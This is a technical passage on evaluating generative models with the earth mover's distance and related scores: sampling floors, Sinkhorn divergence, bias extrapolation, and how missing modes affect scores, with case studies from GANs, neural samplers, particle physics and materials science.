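Dividing by the standard deviation makes tasks with different units comparable, but the z-score is not a measure of how wrong a model is. Suppose the data have two tight modes of equal weight, one unit apart, and a model splits its samples 60 to 40. The population distance is 0.1. The formula for two modes gives these averages:

| Points a side | Score | Chance level | Score minus chance level | z-score |
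|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.105 | 0.056 | 0.049 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.018 | 0.082 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.006 | 0.094 | 22 |

The model is the same in every row, but its z-score rises twentyfold. The usual interpretation of z-scores is also slightly inaccurate here, because shuffled EMDs do not follow a normal distribution. In this example, a perfect model exceeds a z-score of 2 about 4.5% of the time, compared with 2.3% under a normal distribution.

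The table also shows why subtracting the floor does not recover the population distance. With 100 points a side, the score of 0.105 was nearly right, and subtracting 0.056 halved it. For a perfect model, a chance imbalance in either direction raises the score. When the model really does put too much mass in one mode, an imbalance one way raises the score and an imbalance the other way lowers it, so most of the bias cancels and little needs to be subtracted. In high dimensions the result depends on which floor the evaluator uses. For the mean-output model in 1,000 dimensions, whose population distance is 31.6, subtracting the real-against-real floor gives a negative number, and subtracting the shuffled average gives about 10. The shuffled version at least ranks the mean-output model behind a perfect one, whose average difference is zero.

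Scores from different sample sizes are not comparable, because the score expected by chance depends on sample size. With two equal modes and 10,000 real points, a perfect model scores 0.040 if it generates 100 samples and 0.013 if it generates 1,000, so it would look three times better with the larger sample. Subtracting one score from another does not remove the problem. Hung points to research that subtracts the distance between politicians and economic elites from the distance between politicians and voters. The voter and elite samples have different sizes, so the scores expected by chance do not cancel.

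### The Sinkhorn divergence

Another approach is to change the distance so that it has a smaller floor. The Sinkhorn divergence subtracts from the regularised transport cost the cost of moving each set onto itself:

S_ε(P, Q) = OT_ε(P, Q) − ½ OT_ε(P, P) − ½ OT_ε(Q, Q).

OT_ε is the minimum, over all transport plans, of the average distance plus ε times the plan's KL divergence from the plan that spreads mass evenly. The Sinkhorn divergence takes three runs of Sinkhorn's algorithm instead of one, because it also needs the OT_ε of each sample with itself. These self-terms remove the bias from regularisation, but not the bias from sampling. As ε shrinks to zero, they vanish and the divergence becomes the ordinary EMD, including the full score that finite samples produce by chance.

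Sampling error is smaller when ε is larger. Genans and Wintenberger give the error from using n points as proportional to n^(−1/2) ε^(−d/2), where d is the smaller of the two intrinsic dimensions. With ε fixed, quadrupling the number of points halves the error in any dimension. Lowering ε to get closer to the true transport cost increases the error, and the increase is greater in higher dimensions. In 20 dimensions, halving ε multiplies the error bound by 1,024, and compensating for that takes about a million times as many points.

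At the other extreme, with unlimited ε, every transport cost becomes the average of its whole distance table. For the four models in 1,000 dimensions this gives:

| Spread of the model's output | Population distance | Sinkhorn divergence, unlimited ε, 10,000 points a side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always the mean) | 31.6 | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 0.25 |
| 1 (perfect) | 0 | 0.004 |

The divergence ranks the models correctly, unlike the EMD, which reverses their order. But it no longer measures how far mass has to move, and it barely detects the error in the model with 80% of the right spread. In this limit it is a form of the maximum mean discrepancy.

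Much software uses squared ground distances by default. With squared distances, the Sinkhorn divergence reduces to the squared distance between the two means as ε goes to infinity, so a model that always outputs the data mean would score as well as a perfect one. With squared distances and a large ε, the divergence can therefore be low even when the model has completely collapsed.

Evaluators can use the divergence to rank models at one stated ε and one sample size. Hung objects that the smoothed plan's cost can't be read simply as an average distance moved, as an EMD can. This matters to researchers who care about the size of a gap as well as the ranking.

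### Estimating the floor from nearest neighbours

Genans and Wintenberger estimate the sampling error without any matching. Given n sample points, they draw N fresh points from the same distribution and average the distance from each fresh point to the nearest sample point. For example, if the sample is {0, 4, 10} and the fresh points are 1, 3, 6 and 9, the nearest distances are 1, 1, 2 and 1, and the estimate is 1.25.

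This average estimates the transport distance from the whole distribution to the n points when each point is weighted by the share of the distribution nearest to it. With those weights, the best plan sends all the mass to its nearest point. An ordinary empirical distribution gives every point the weight 1/n, which can only increase the distance. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on the distance between a sample and its distribution, and also on the average floor between two samples. The 41.4 in the 1,000-dimensional example is such a bound.

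Estimating the floor takes N times n distance computations, which the program can process in pieces without storing a table. This makes it possible to estimate a floor for a reference set of a million points, where an exact matching would be infeasible. For data of bounded extent, the estimate's error shrinks like 1/√N.

The same calculation at two sample sizes gives the intrinsic dimension. If E(n) is the average nearest distance with n points and the error shrinks like n^(−1/d), then

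d = log η / (log E(n) − log E(ηn)).

If the average falls from 2.00 with 2,000 points to 1.92 with 3,000, then d is log 1.5 / log(2.00/1.92), or about 9.9. Because the drop is so small, an error of one percentage point in the ratio moves the estimate to about 8 or 13 when the true dimension is 10, so N has to be large.

Genans and Wintenberger tested the estimator on three datasets with 20 coordinates, each built to have an effective dimension of 10. Every method tested succeeded on a single Gaussian that varied in 10 directions. The other two datasets were mixtures with 80% of the mass in two dimensions and 20% in ten. On these, the standard geometric estimators failed, while the nearest-neighbour method gave an estimate near 10. A method that solves full matching problems did as well but took about 10 seconds on a GPU, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for the nearest-neighbour method.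 The estimate applies only to the range of sample sizes used to compute it, because the dimension of real data can change with scale.

### Extrapolating the bias away

Genans and Wintenberger then use the dimension to remove the bias from an estimate of the squared W2. They compute the Sinkhorn divergence at sample sizes n and 2n, and lower ε with sample size in proportion to n^(−1/(d+4)), which makes the error from regularisation and the error from sampling shrink at the same rate, n^(−γ), where γ = 2/(d + 4). If the divergence at size n is the true value plus C n^(−γ), the one at size 2n is the true value plus 2^(−γ) C n^(−γ). The unknown C cancels in

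(2^γ S₂ₙ − Sₙ) / (2^γ − 1),

which leaves the true value. This is Richardson extrapolation, a standard trick in numerical analysis.

With d = 10, the weights on the two divergences are 10.6 and −9.6, so the formula magnifies errors in either about tenfold. To reduce the noise, Genans and Wintenberger average the smaller-sample term over several random subsets (12 in their image experiments).

They tested the method on three image datasets, with n = 1,000. To know the right answer, they moved the images with the gradient of a convex function, which is always an optimal transport map for squared distances. Errors in the estimated squared W2 were:

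| Dataset | Sinkhorn divergence | Extrapolation in ε only | Extrapolation in ε and n |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.210 | 1.007 | 0.089 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.852 | 0.849 | 0.259 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.788 | 0.706 | 0.219 |

The full extrapolation took about 3 seconds, and the plain divergence took less than 1 second. A version with a quarter of the sample size took about as long as the plain divergence and cut the error by about half or more on every dataset. Extrapolating in ε alone hardly helped, which suggests most of the error came from sampling.

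The cancellation works only if the sampling bias has exactly the assumed form. Genans and Wintenberger prove that the bias is no larger than this, but they assume that it is no smaller. Their experiments also cover a favourable case. The map sends different images to different places, so the "model" distribution never collapses or loses a mode, and its dimension matches that of the data. The experiments therefore don't show that the method is as accurate for a model with those faults. The method also estimates squared W2, so it does not correct an EMD. It supports a statement such as "the squared W2 is about 3.1 under these assumptions", which is still more than a raw sample score supports.

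### Comparing two models

Most evaluators want to know which of two models is closer to the data, but the available results for this comparison are weaker than those for a single model.

The most direct procedure is to score both models against the same reference set with the same number of generated samples, then repeat the comparison several times with fresh generated samples and new reference points. The average difference and its standard error give a confidence interval, but only for the difference between the models' expected scores at that sample size. In the 1,000-dimensional example, such an interval would show with high confidence that the mean-output model scores better than the perfect one.

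A permutation test can also compare the models. The evaluator pools the outputs of models A and B, shuffles their labels, and recomputes the difference between their scores against the fixed reference set. If the original difference is extreme among the shuffled ones, the test shows that the two models have different distributions, which is rarely in doubt, but not which model is closer to the data. Shuffling cannot exactly test whether the models are equally far from the data, because two equally distant models can still have different distributions, in which case their labels are not interchangeable.

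Hung advises against ordinary two-sided intervals for the excess over chance, because cutting the excess off at zero piles up probability there. He suggests dropping the cut-off and reporting a one-sided bound from resampled data. He would treat this bound as a supplementary diagnostic unless simulations in the relevant setting show that it covers the true value as often as it should.

In principle, the triangle inequality can guarantee that model A is closer than model B to the real distribution. The sample EMD differs from the population distance by at most the distance between the real distribution and its sample plus the distance between the model and its sample. The gap between the two models' scores must therefore exceed the sampling errors for both models plus twice the error for the real data. For models about as varied as a standard Gaussian in 20 dimensions, each of those four errors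 is at least 1.8 with 10,000 points, so the gap would have to be more than 7.2. That is larger than the distance between the data and a model that always outputs the centre, which is only 4.4.

These statements apply only to two particular trained models. To claim that one training method beats another, an evaluator also needs several independently trained models from each method, because changing the random seed can change which modes a model covers. Drawing more samples from one model does not show this variation.

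## How a missing mode changes the score

A score clearly above the chance level means that the model's distribution differs from the data distribution, but a missing mode is only one possible cause. The dual form of the EMD gives a lower bound on how much a missing mode adds to the population distance, but whether an evaluator can detect that increase in a sample score depends on the dimension.

### The least a missing mode can cost

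Let S be a region that holds a share p of the real data, such as one cluster. Suppose the model generates nothing in S or within a distance D of it. Define f(x) as D minus the distance from x to S, or 0 where that would be negative. The slope of f is never more than 1, so the dual form allows it. It equals D everywhere in S, so its mean over the real data is at least pD. It equals 0 everywhere the model generates points, so its mean over the model's output is 0. The EMD is at least the difference between these two means, so

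EMD ≥ pD.

In the three-point example from the first section, the model missed a third of the data, and its nearest output was 9 units away from the missed data. The bound gives 9/3 = 3, which is the exact EMD.

The same function covers a model that generates too little in the region instead of nothing. If a share q of the model's output lies within D of S, the mean of f over that output is at most qD, and

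EMD ≥ (p − q)D.

Under the EMD, wrong proportions and partial dropping are the same error, so a model that puts 4% of its samples in a region that holds 10% of the data gets the same bound as a model that completely misses a mode holding 6% of the data.

W2 has a similar bound. Every transport plan has to move a share p of the mass a distance of at least D, so the squared cost is at least pD² and W2 is at least D√p.

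| Share of the data missing | Gap to the nearest output | EMD at least | W2 at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 32 |

Missing a distant mode raises the EMD more than missing a near one of the same size, and missing a rare mode raises it little unless the mode is very far away. In the table, missing one point in a thousand at a distance of 1,000 adds as much to the EMD as missing a tenth of the data at a distance of 10. In a set of medical scans, a rare disease that looks much like healthy tissue has both a small p and a small D, so missing it would barely change the EMD.

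The bounds are exact only when the surplus mass is at distance D. If the model spreads it over modes farther away, the earth mover's distance is larger.

### Ten modes in 2 and in 100 dimensions

Suppose the data have ten equally common modes, each a Gaussian of width 1 in every direction, with their centres 10 units apart in a row. The model reproduces nine modes but drops the one at the end of the row, and the neighbouring mode gets 20% of the samples instead of 10%. Moving a tenth of the mass by 10 units corrects this, so the population EMD is at most 1. Taking f to be position along the row, the means of f for the data and the model differ by 1, so the EMD is also at least 1. It is therefore exactly 1 in any number of dimensions.

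An evaluator compares 10,000 real points with 10,000 generated ones. In 2 dimensions, even a perfect model scores about 0.6, for two reasons:

- Within each mode, the matching has to pair about 1,000 real points with about 1,000 generated ones, and the partners are typically about 0.15 apart.
- Each mode should receive 1,000 points from each sample, but chance typically makes the count wrong by about 30. Taken over both samples and all ten modes, about 1.7% of the mass ends up in the wrong mode. It has to move at least 10 units, and often more, because the nearest mode in the row may not have a surplus. This adds about 0.43 on average.

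A more compact layout would reduce the second amount, but never below 0.17. Dropping the mode raises the score by about 1, to roughly 1.6.

In 100 dimensions, two points drawn from the same mode are typically 14.1 apart, and choosing the best match among 1,000 points only reduces this to between 11 and 12, which is the chance level. A real point from the missing mode has to be matched with a generated point from the next mode, whose centre is 10 units away. The noise within each mode is spread over almost every direction, nearly all of them at right angles to the row of modes, so the squares of the two distances add. If the typical distance within a mode is 11.8, the new distance is √(11.8² + 10²) ≈ 15.5, which is only 3.7 more. This increase affects a tenth of the points, and the solver offsets a little of it because the neighbouring mode has twice as many generated points to choose from,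 so the score rises by about 0.3.

| | 2 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Population EMD after the drop | 1 | 1 |
| Chance level with 10,000 points a side | about 0.6 | between 11 and 12 |
| Rise in the score | about 1 | about 0.3 |
| Run-to-run spread of the chance level | about 0.2 | below 0.1 |

If s is the typical distance within a mode and D is the distance between mode centres, each missing point adds roughly √(s² + D²) − s to the transport cost. This is close to D when D is much larger than s, and close to D²/(2s) when D is smaller than s, so the penalty for missing a mode shrinks quickly as the modes get closer. In the 100-dimensional example, placing the centres 5 apart instead of 10 would reduce the extra cost from 3.7 to about 1.0.

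### When an evaluator can detect the drop

In 100 dimensions, where the chance level is nearly 12, dropping the mode raises the score by only about 3%. This rise can still be detected because the chance level barely changes from run to run. The missing mode is detectable if the expected rise is at least two or three times the standard deviation of the chance level, which an evaluator can estimate by repeating the real-against-real baseline on fresh splits. In both columns of the table the rise is several times this standard deviation, so 10,000 points are enough to detect the missing mode.

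The spread in this example comes mostly from the random counts per mode. In 2 dimensions, missing a mode with 1% of the data would raise the score by 0.1, half the spread of 0.2. For the increase to be twice the spread, each sample would need about 150,000 points. With 10,000 points per sample, the smallest missing mode that meets this threshold holds about 4% of the data.

If the evaluator can tell which mode each sample belongs to, counting the samples in each mode detects a missing mode far better than the earth mover's distance does. A perfect model would put about 100 of its 10,000 samples in a mode with 1% of the data, so finding none there shows that the model has missed the mode. Even if a mode has only 0.1% of the data, a perfect model would leave it empty in only about one in 22,000 runs.

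Switching to W2 doesn't help. It gives larger values for missing rare modes, but it also magnifies chance imbalances. In the 2-dimensional example, a perfect model already has a W2 of about 2, and dropping a mode raises it to about 3.7.

The rule also assumes that the model has no other faults. In 100 dimensions, a model whose modes are all about 5% too narrow scores about 0.3 lower than a perfect one, for the same reason that the mean-output model scored so well. A model that also missed a mode would score near the chance level. The dropping test by Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by using only real photographs.

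### What a small distance guarantees

Zhong, Mo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* that a small global distance doesn't ensure mode coverage. A global distance adds up discrepancies over the whole space, so a model can neglect a rare mode, match the common ones better, and still have a low total.

In one example, the data has three modes on a line, each of width 1. The main mode holds 90% of the data, and two side modes, 10 units to either side, hold 5% each. The model is a single Gaussian centred on the main mode. The total variation between model and data is at most 0.1 and the KL divergence is at most 0.16, yet the chance that the model generates a point in either side mode is about one in a billion, when it should be one in ten.

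Zhong and colleagues list the Wasserstein distance among the global measures but give no value for it here. The EMD of the pair works out to 0.92.

A small EMD does guarantee something, though. Rearranging the bound gives

q ≥ p − EMD/D,

so the model must put at least that share of its output within D of the mode. In the three-mode example, the edges of neighbouring modes are about 4 units apart, counting three widths as the edge. With D = 4, an EMD of 0.92 guarantees nothing about a mode that holds 5% of the data. To guarantee that each side mode gets at least half its share, the EMD would have to be below 0.1. Total variation gives a similar guarantee without any D, since a model can't miss a mode that holds more of the data than the total variation between them.

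The guarantee applies to the population distance. The sample score is on average at least as large, so a small sample score still supports the guarantee. In high dimensions, however, the sample score is never small. In the 100-dimensional example, even a perfect model scores above 11, which is too high to guarantee anything about any of the ten modes.

Zhong and colleagues propose defining coverage pointwise instead of by a small distance. A model with density g covers data with density p if g(x) ≥ ψ p(x) at every point x, for some reasonably large constant ψ between 0 and 1. The total variation distance between p and g is then at most 1 − ψ. But a total variation distance within that bound doesn't guarantee coverage, as the three-mode example shows.

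They also give a way to reach this kind of coverage with models that individually fall short:

1. Train a generator on the data.
2. Train a classifier to separate its output from its training data, and use the classifier to estimate how densely the generator covers each data point.
3. Double the weight of every point that it covers too thinly.
4. Train a new generator on the reweighted data and repeat. The number of rounds needs to grow only with the logarithm of the dataset size.
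5. To generate a sample, pick one of the generators at random.

The theorem requires each generator to approximate its own reweighted data moderately well. If the total variation distance is at most 0.1 for every generator, ψ is at least 1/30. This rules out a completely missing mode, but the mixture could still generate a mode at one thirtieth of its correct frequency.

In their image test, they mixed the 60,000 clothing images of Fashion-MNIST with 100 handwritten 1s, so the 1s made up 0.17% of the data. They then generated 900,000 images from each method and used a classifier to count the 1s. A perfect model would have produced about 1,500. The classifier counted 289 from their mixture of 30 generators, 60 from AdaGAN, an earlier method that also combines generators, and 13 from a single large GAN. When they looked at the images, they found that the 1s counted for AdaGAN and the single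 GAN were classifier errors, so a few misclassified samples can make an empty mode look occupied. If each 1 lies at a distance D from the nearest clothing image, losing all the 1s adds only about 0.0017 D to the EMD.

### Reading the transport plan point by point

The EMD averages the distances between matched points, and the individual distances contain more information than their average. Bischoff and colleagues draw the optimal matching as arrows coloured by transport cost, and the same plot can be used to check mode coverage.

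In the ten-mode example in 2 dimensions, about 1,000 real points travel roughly 10 units, all of them from the same mode. Under a perfect model, between 170 and 430 points would still travel that far because the number of points in each mode varies randomly, but they would be spread over several modes.

In 100 dimensions the plan is much clearer than the score. The average distance rises from about 11.8 to 12.1, but the points of the missing mode travel about 15 while the others still travel about 12. Individual distances vary by only about 0.9 within a mode, so the two groups hardly overlap. An evaluator can use this in four steps:

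1. Solve the matching exactly, since Sinkhorn's algorithm blurs the plan, and record the distance from each real point to its partner.
2. Do the same with a second real sample in place of the generated one.
3. Group the real points by class, or by cluster if there are no classes, and compare each group's average distance with its average in the real-against-real matching.
4. For any group that stands out, count the generated samples that fall in it.

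The fourth step is necessary because a long distance doesn't always mean that a mode is missing. Suppose the model drops the first mode in the row and gives its share to the fourth. One optimal plan moves the first mode's points 30 units to the fourth. Another moves the first mode's points to the second mode, the second's to the third, and the third's to the fourth, each by 10 units. Both plans give a population EMD of 3, but the second makes the second and third modes look badly covered, although the model reproduces them perfectly. This chain is always the optimal plan under W2, and in 100 dimensions it is also optimal under the ordinary EMD, since the extra transport cost of a move grows faster than its length. The counts resolve the ambiguity, because only the first mode has too few samples.

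Outliers cause a different error. If the model covers all the real data but also generates one point far from it, the transport plan has to match some real point to that outlier, and the real point then looks uncovered. Checking the distance from the real point to its nearest generated point, which is the idea behind Chamfer distance, reveals the error. Nearest distances can't replace the transport plan, because one generated point can be the nearest to a thousand real ones, so they don't detect wrong proportions.

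### GANs on one to three modes

In *Generative Adversarial Network Performance in Low-Dimensional Settings*, Jimenez, Koepke and colleagues (2021) measured the EMD for Wasserstein GANs trained on six artificial targets with known modes. Three targets were one-dimensional, with one, two and three Gaussian modes. The others were two-dimensional: a Gaussian, a pair of Gaussians and a spiral called the Swiss roll. For each target and training sample size, up to 1,000 points, they trained 100 GANs, compared 10,000 generated points from each with 10,000 real ones, and averaged the EMD, which they computed with Sinkhorn's algorithm.

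They also measured the chance level by comparing two real samples of 10,000 points. In one dimension it was 0.018 for one mode, 0.072 for two and 0.117 for three. The exact one-dimensional formula gives 0.018 for a Gaussian of width 1 and 0.070 for their two-mode target, two such Gaussians 10 units apart. About 0.056 of that 0.070 comes from random differences in how many points fall in each mode. Adding a second mode therefore quadrupled the chance level, although nothing else about the data became harder to sample. In two dimensions the chance level instead fell from 0.057 for one mode to 0.042 for two, probably because the modes of the two-mode target were narrower or closer together.

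The GANs' error also grew with the number of modes. In one dimension it fell roughly as N^(−0.47), where N is the size of the training sample. This is close to the 1/√N error of random counts, as the bound would suggest. With 100 training points from two equal modes, chance typically puts about four too many in one of them. A GAN that copied these proportions perfectly would have an EMD of about 0.4 even if it made no other error. Jimenez and colleagues propose drawing a fixed number of training points from each mode, which would remove this part of the error. In two dimensions the error fell much more slowly, as N^(−0.19).

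The main fault Jimenez and colleagues found was that the GANs placed too many points in the gap between modes, rather than missing a mode. They call this bridge bias. In the two-mode target only 0.13% of the data lie in the gap, and the GANs placed far more there, even with 1,000 training points. They suggest this may happen because a generator is a continuous function, which can't jump from one mode to another. Bridge bias raises the EMD only slightly, because a point in the gap is never far from a mode. If 3% of the samples lay in the gap, they would add about 0.12 to the EMD, whereas dropping one of the two modes would add 5.

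### Leaving out ImageNet classes

Bischoff and colleagues tested how several distances respond when a generator covers only some of its classes. They used a diffusion model that generates images of a requested class to make sets covering between 10 and 1,000 classes, and compared these with the ImageNet test set, which has 100 images in each of 1,000 classes. As a control, they made sets of matching size with images drawn at random from all the classes. They compared the sets on 2,048 features from the Inception network, using FID, the maximum mean discrepancy, the accuracy of a classifier trained to separate real from generated images, and a sliced Wasserstein distance. They did not compute the full EMD.

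All four scores were clearly worse than the control when the set covered few classes, but became comparable to it at about 800 of the 1,000 classes. A model that never generates a fifth of the classes could therefore score about the same as one that covers them all.

The bound can explain this result. Each class holds only 0.1% of the data, and many classes have close relatives, such as the dozens of dog breeds. A missing class's share can go to a similar class nearby, so D is small. This setting may also make the scores look more sensitive than they usually are, because the Inception network was trained to separate exactly these classes. Bischoff and colleagues note that a different network, such as one trained to match images with captions, can be less sensitive to them.

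A second experiment fitted a single two-dimensional Gaussian to data with two unequal modes, minimising a different distance each time. The sliced Wasserstein distance produced a wide Gaussian that covered both modes and the empty space between them. The maximum mean discrepancy and the classifier score each produced a narrow Gaussian on the larger mode. With a mixture of two Gaussians instead, every distance recovered both modes.

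Whether minimising a global distance leads a model to neglect rare modes depends on the distance and on what the model can represent. In the three-mode example of Zhong and colleagues, the Gaussian closest to the data in W2 has a standard deviation of about 2.8 instead of 1, because widening it towards the side modes reduces the distance. It still doesn't resemble the data, since it puts only about 3% of its samples more than 6 units from the centre, where the data have 10%, and it puts samples in the gaps between the modes.

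### Samplers that report both a distance and a count

Research on neural samplers directly compares distances with mode counts. A neural sampler learns to draw from a distribution given by a formula, such as the energy of a molecule, without example data. Researchers test these samplers on artificial mixtures, so they know every mode and can draw exact reference samples.

Wang and Yu trained samplers with two objectives, reverse KL and log-variance. One target had 40 equal modes scattered over a square 80 units wide. They counted a mode as covered if at least 20 of 2,000 samples fell within three mode widths of its centre. Samplers trained with either objective covered all 40 modes, but the exact W1 was 3.3 for reverse KL and 4.5 for log-variance. Changing one training setting moved W1 between 3.2 and more than 5, while all 40 modes stayed covered.

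The mode count is insensitive to moderate errors in the mode weights because each mode should receive 2.5% of the samples but needs only 1% to be counted. The KL divergence between the model's mode weights and the true ones was 0.055 for the better objective, which corresponds to a typical mode being about a third too heavy or too light. This error increases W1. Part of the W1 score of 3.3 is also sampling noise, since two samples of 2,000 points from the true distribution would probably score between 1 and 2.

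Counts need calibration too. If a Gaussian mode is equally wide in every direction, a ball of three standard deviations around its centre holds 99% of its points in 2 dimensions, 66% in 8 and 9% in 16. In 32 dimensions the ball holds about 2 points in 100,000, so even a perfect model would fail a test that counts the samples inside it.

On an 8-dimensional target with eight unequal modes, W2 and the mode weights ranked the two objectives differently. Both objectives covered every mode. Reverse KL had the lower W2, 1.90 against 2.02, but its mode weights were much worse, with a KL divergence of 0.213 against 0.052. The W2 values are suspect because the mode centres are typically about 18 units apart, so moving even 5% of the mass between two of them would give a W2 of about 4. They were also computed with the same Sinkhorn settings that gave an implausibly low W2 in the 16-dimensional test.

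Wang and Yu's results in 32 dimensions contradict each other. The target has two modes 11.3 units apart, with two thirds and one third of the mass. They report that the log-variance sampler collapsed to a single mode in every run, but its W2 is 0.96. If the sampler had missed even the smaller mode, W2 would be at least 11.3 × √(1/3), or about 6.5. The KL divergence of the mode weights is also too low for a collapse, at 0.098, when an empty mode would make it at least 0.41. Stopping Sinkhorn's algorithm early can hide wrong proportions between two occupied modes, but it shouldn't hide an empty one, because the empty mode's mass can only be matched to samples in the other mode. Either the sampler did reach both modes or the printed W2 is in different units. An evaluator could find this conflict by applying the bound to the table, without running any code.

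*Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests samplers on larger mixtures of 40, 80 and 120 modes in the plane, with measures that include Wasserstein distances and total variation. With 120 equal modes, each holds 0.8% of the mass. If a sampler missed one mode and that mass had to move 7 units, the EMD would rise by only about 0.06, so these scores mostly reflect the proportions across all the modes and are not very sensitive to any single one.

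In *Wasserstein Gradient Flows and Forward-Only Diffusion Are Not Enough for Multimodal Sampling*, McBride, Khandagale and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which every mode has samples but the proportions are wrong. Their target has two narrow modes, one ten times as heavy as the other. They increased the separation between the modes and ran three samplers that move points by following the local slope of the distribution. For each run they reported the squared W2 to exact samples, the average log-probability of the samples, and the fraction of samples on the heavier mode's side. They included exact samples as a baseline to show the chance level of each measure.

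For the diffusion sampler, quality broke down sharply once the separation passed about 0.87, the point at which the theory predicted that points would take longer to cross the gap than the simulation lasted. The two other samplers failed at smaller separations, and the same pattern appeared in 10 dimensions. The starting points come from a Gaussian centred between the modes, so if none crossed, about half would end up on each side, but the heavier mode should have 91%. At a separation of 0.87, moving the misplaced 41% gives a squared W2 of about 0.31, even though both modes would be counted as covered.

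## Scoring low-dimensional summaries instead of whole samples

In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian example, a perfect model scored at least 41.4 with 10,000 points in each sample, while a model that always output the mean scored 31.6. An evaluator can rank the two models correctly without collecting more data by replacing each point with its distance from the centre and computing the EMD between the real and generated distances. The mean-output model still scores 31.6, but the perfect model now scores about 0.013.

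The floor is lower because the summaries are one-dimensional. The earth mover's distance between two samples of n draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian averages 1.8/√n standard deviations, and the distances from the centre have a standard deviation of 0.7. The earth mover's distance is also faster to compute, because it requires sorting the values instead of matching the samples.

If the summaries of two samples never differ by more than the distance between the samples, the EMD between summaries is a lower bound on the EMD between whole samples. This is because any transport plan for the samples also works for their summaries, and the average distance moved is no larger. A large EMD between summaries therefore shows that the model is far from the data.

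A small value shows much less. Suppose a model puts all its samples on a single ray from the centre, with the right spread of distances. It scores 0.013, the same as a perfect model, although its population distance is at least 31.6.

### One physical quantity at a time

In the sciences, the natural summaries are quantities that researchers already measure. In *Evaluating generative models in high energy physics*, Kansal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce in high-energy collisions. They distorted simulated gluon jets in seven ways that imitate common faults of generative models. Three distortions reweighted the jets to change the distribution of their masses, and four altered the particles directly.

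They then compared several scores, including the EMD between jet masses alone, the EMD on 36 physical features taken together, and the Fréchet distance (the formula behind FID) on the same 36 features. The table shows how far each score rose above its value for two real samples, in standard deviations of that value:

| Distortion | EMD, jet mass only | EMD, 36 features together | Fréchet distance, 36 features |
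|---|---|---|---|
| Masses smeared | 37 | 6 | 580 |
| Masses smeared and shifted up | 114 | 7 | 760 |
| Tail of the masses removed | 7 | 0.06 | 66 |
| All particle features smeared | 28 | 14 | 610 |
| One particle angle smeared | 12 | 0.8 | 103 |
| Particle momentum smeared | 4 | 0.9 | 64 |
| Particle momentum shifted up | 111 | 4 | 830 |

The EMD on jet mass alone outperformed the joint EMD on 36 features in every row. Removing the tail, which is a form of mode dropping, left the joint EMD at 0.016, slightly below the 0.02 between two real samples. However, part of the gap comes from sample size. The jet-mass EMD used up to 50,000 jets, while Kansal and colleagues found the joint EMD impractical beyond samples on the order of 1,000.

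The Fréchet distance did best, but it depends only on means and covariances. In a simpler test, Kansal and colleagues compared a two-dimensional Gaussian with a mixture of two Gaussians that had the same mean and covariance. The Fréchet distance did not change, while the EMD rose from 0.016 to 0.191. They also corrected the Fréchet distance for its sampling bias by computing it at ten batch sizes of 20,000 or more and extrapolating linearly to an infinite batch size.

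Separate EMDs for each feature have the opposite weakness, because they ignore how features vary together. Another of the two-dimensional tests removed the correlation between the coordinates but left each coordinate's distribution unchanged. Both one-dimensional EMDs would therefore be zero, but the joint EMD rose to 0.077.

Kansal and colleagues recommend reporting the Fréchet distance on physical features, a kernel distance on the same features, and the EMD of each important feature on its own. Their comparison of two GANs that generate jets shows why several scores are useful. The jet-mass EMDs were 0.54 ± 0.06 and 0.56 ± 0.08 (in units of 10⁻³), too close to separate the models. The Fréchet distances did separate them, at 0.30 and 0.66, against 0.08 for real jets. The EMDs still helped to locate the faults by showing that the weaker GAN's momentum distribution matched the real one to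 within the statistical error.

Any one-number summary can also miss the property that matters most. In *A Chemically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Generative Models in Materials Discovery*, Veillon, Klipfel and colleagues (2026) moved the atoms of known crystals by increasing random amounts, up to 1.5 angstroms. The EMD between the densities of the moved crystals and those of a test set stayed at 0.0085, because moving atoms inside a cell doesn't change its mass or volume. The EMD between formation energies rose from 0.004 to 0.52.

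The ranking of real models also depended on the choice. On a large database of simulated crystals, the diffusion model GemsDiff had the best EMDs for both density and energy, but only 3.8% of its crystals were stable, unique and new, compared with 8.7% for another model, DiffCSP. A model can match the overall distribution of energies and still produce few crystals that are stable for their composition.

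### Energy and magnetisation

Researchers who train neural samplers often report an EMD or W2 between energies, since the energy function is the one thing they always have. This summary is very sensitive to small local errors but can be completely insensitive to a missing mode.

A sampler can match the distribution of one summary exactly and still miss a mode, as in the Ising model, a standard test in physics. The model is a grid of spins, each +1 or −1, and the energy is lower when neighbouring spins match. Flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so at low temperature there are two equally likely modes, one mostly +1 and one mostly −1. A sampler that produced only the first mode would have exactly the right distribution of energies but the wrong distribution of magnetisation, the average spin. If the modes have magnetisations of about ±0.8, half the mass has to move about 1.6, so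 the EMD between the true and sampled magnetisation distributions is about 0.8.

*Energy-based generator matching* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports EMDs for both energy and magnetisation. On a 5-by-5 grid at low temperature, the paper's best sampler had an energy EMD of 0.60, compared with 0.71 for Gibbs sampling, a classical method that updates one variable at a time. The Gibbs result had a run-to-run spread of 0.43, so the energy EMDs hardly separate the two samplers. The magnetisation EMDs were 0.04 for the paper's sampler and 0.23 for Gibbs sampling, probably because the four Gibbs chains spent unequal time in the two modes. With modes at ±0.8, a distance of 0.23 corresponds to about 14% of the samples being in the wrong mode.

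Molecules rarely have a convenient quantity like magnetisation, but the evaluator can compare the energy score with a score on the samples. Suppose a 60-dimensional target has two identical Gaussian modes of width 0.01, 1 unit apart. The energy within a mode grows with the squared distance from its centre, and the table gives this energy in units of the thermal energy.

| Fault | EMD between energies | Population EMD between samples |
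|---|---|---|
| One mode missing | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both modes present, each 10% too wide | 6.3 | 0.008 |

A low energy score with a high sample score suggests that the model is missing a mode or has the wrong proportions. If the energy score is high but the sample score is low, the model is probably making small errors of shape, such as placing atoms slightly too close together. In this example the sampling floor of the full EMD is at most about 0.11, the distance between two random points in one mode, so a sample score of 0.5 would be clearly above that floor.

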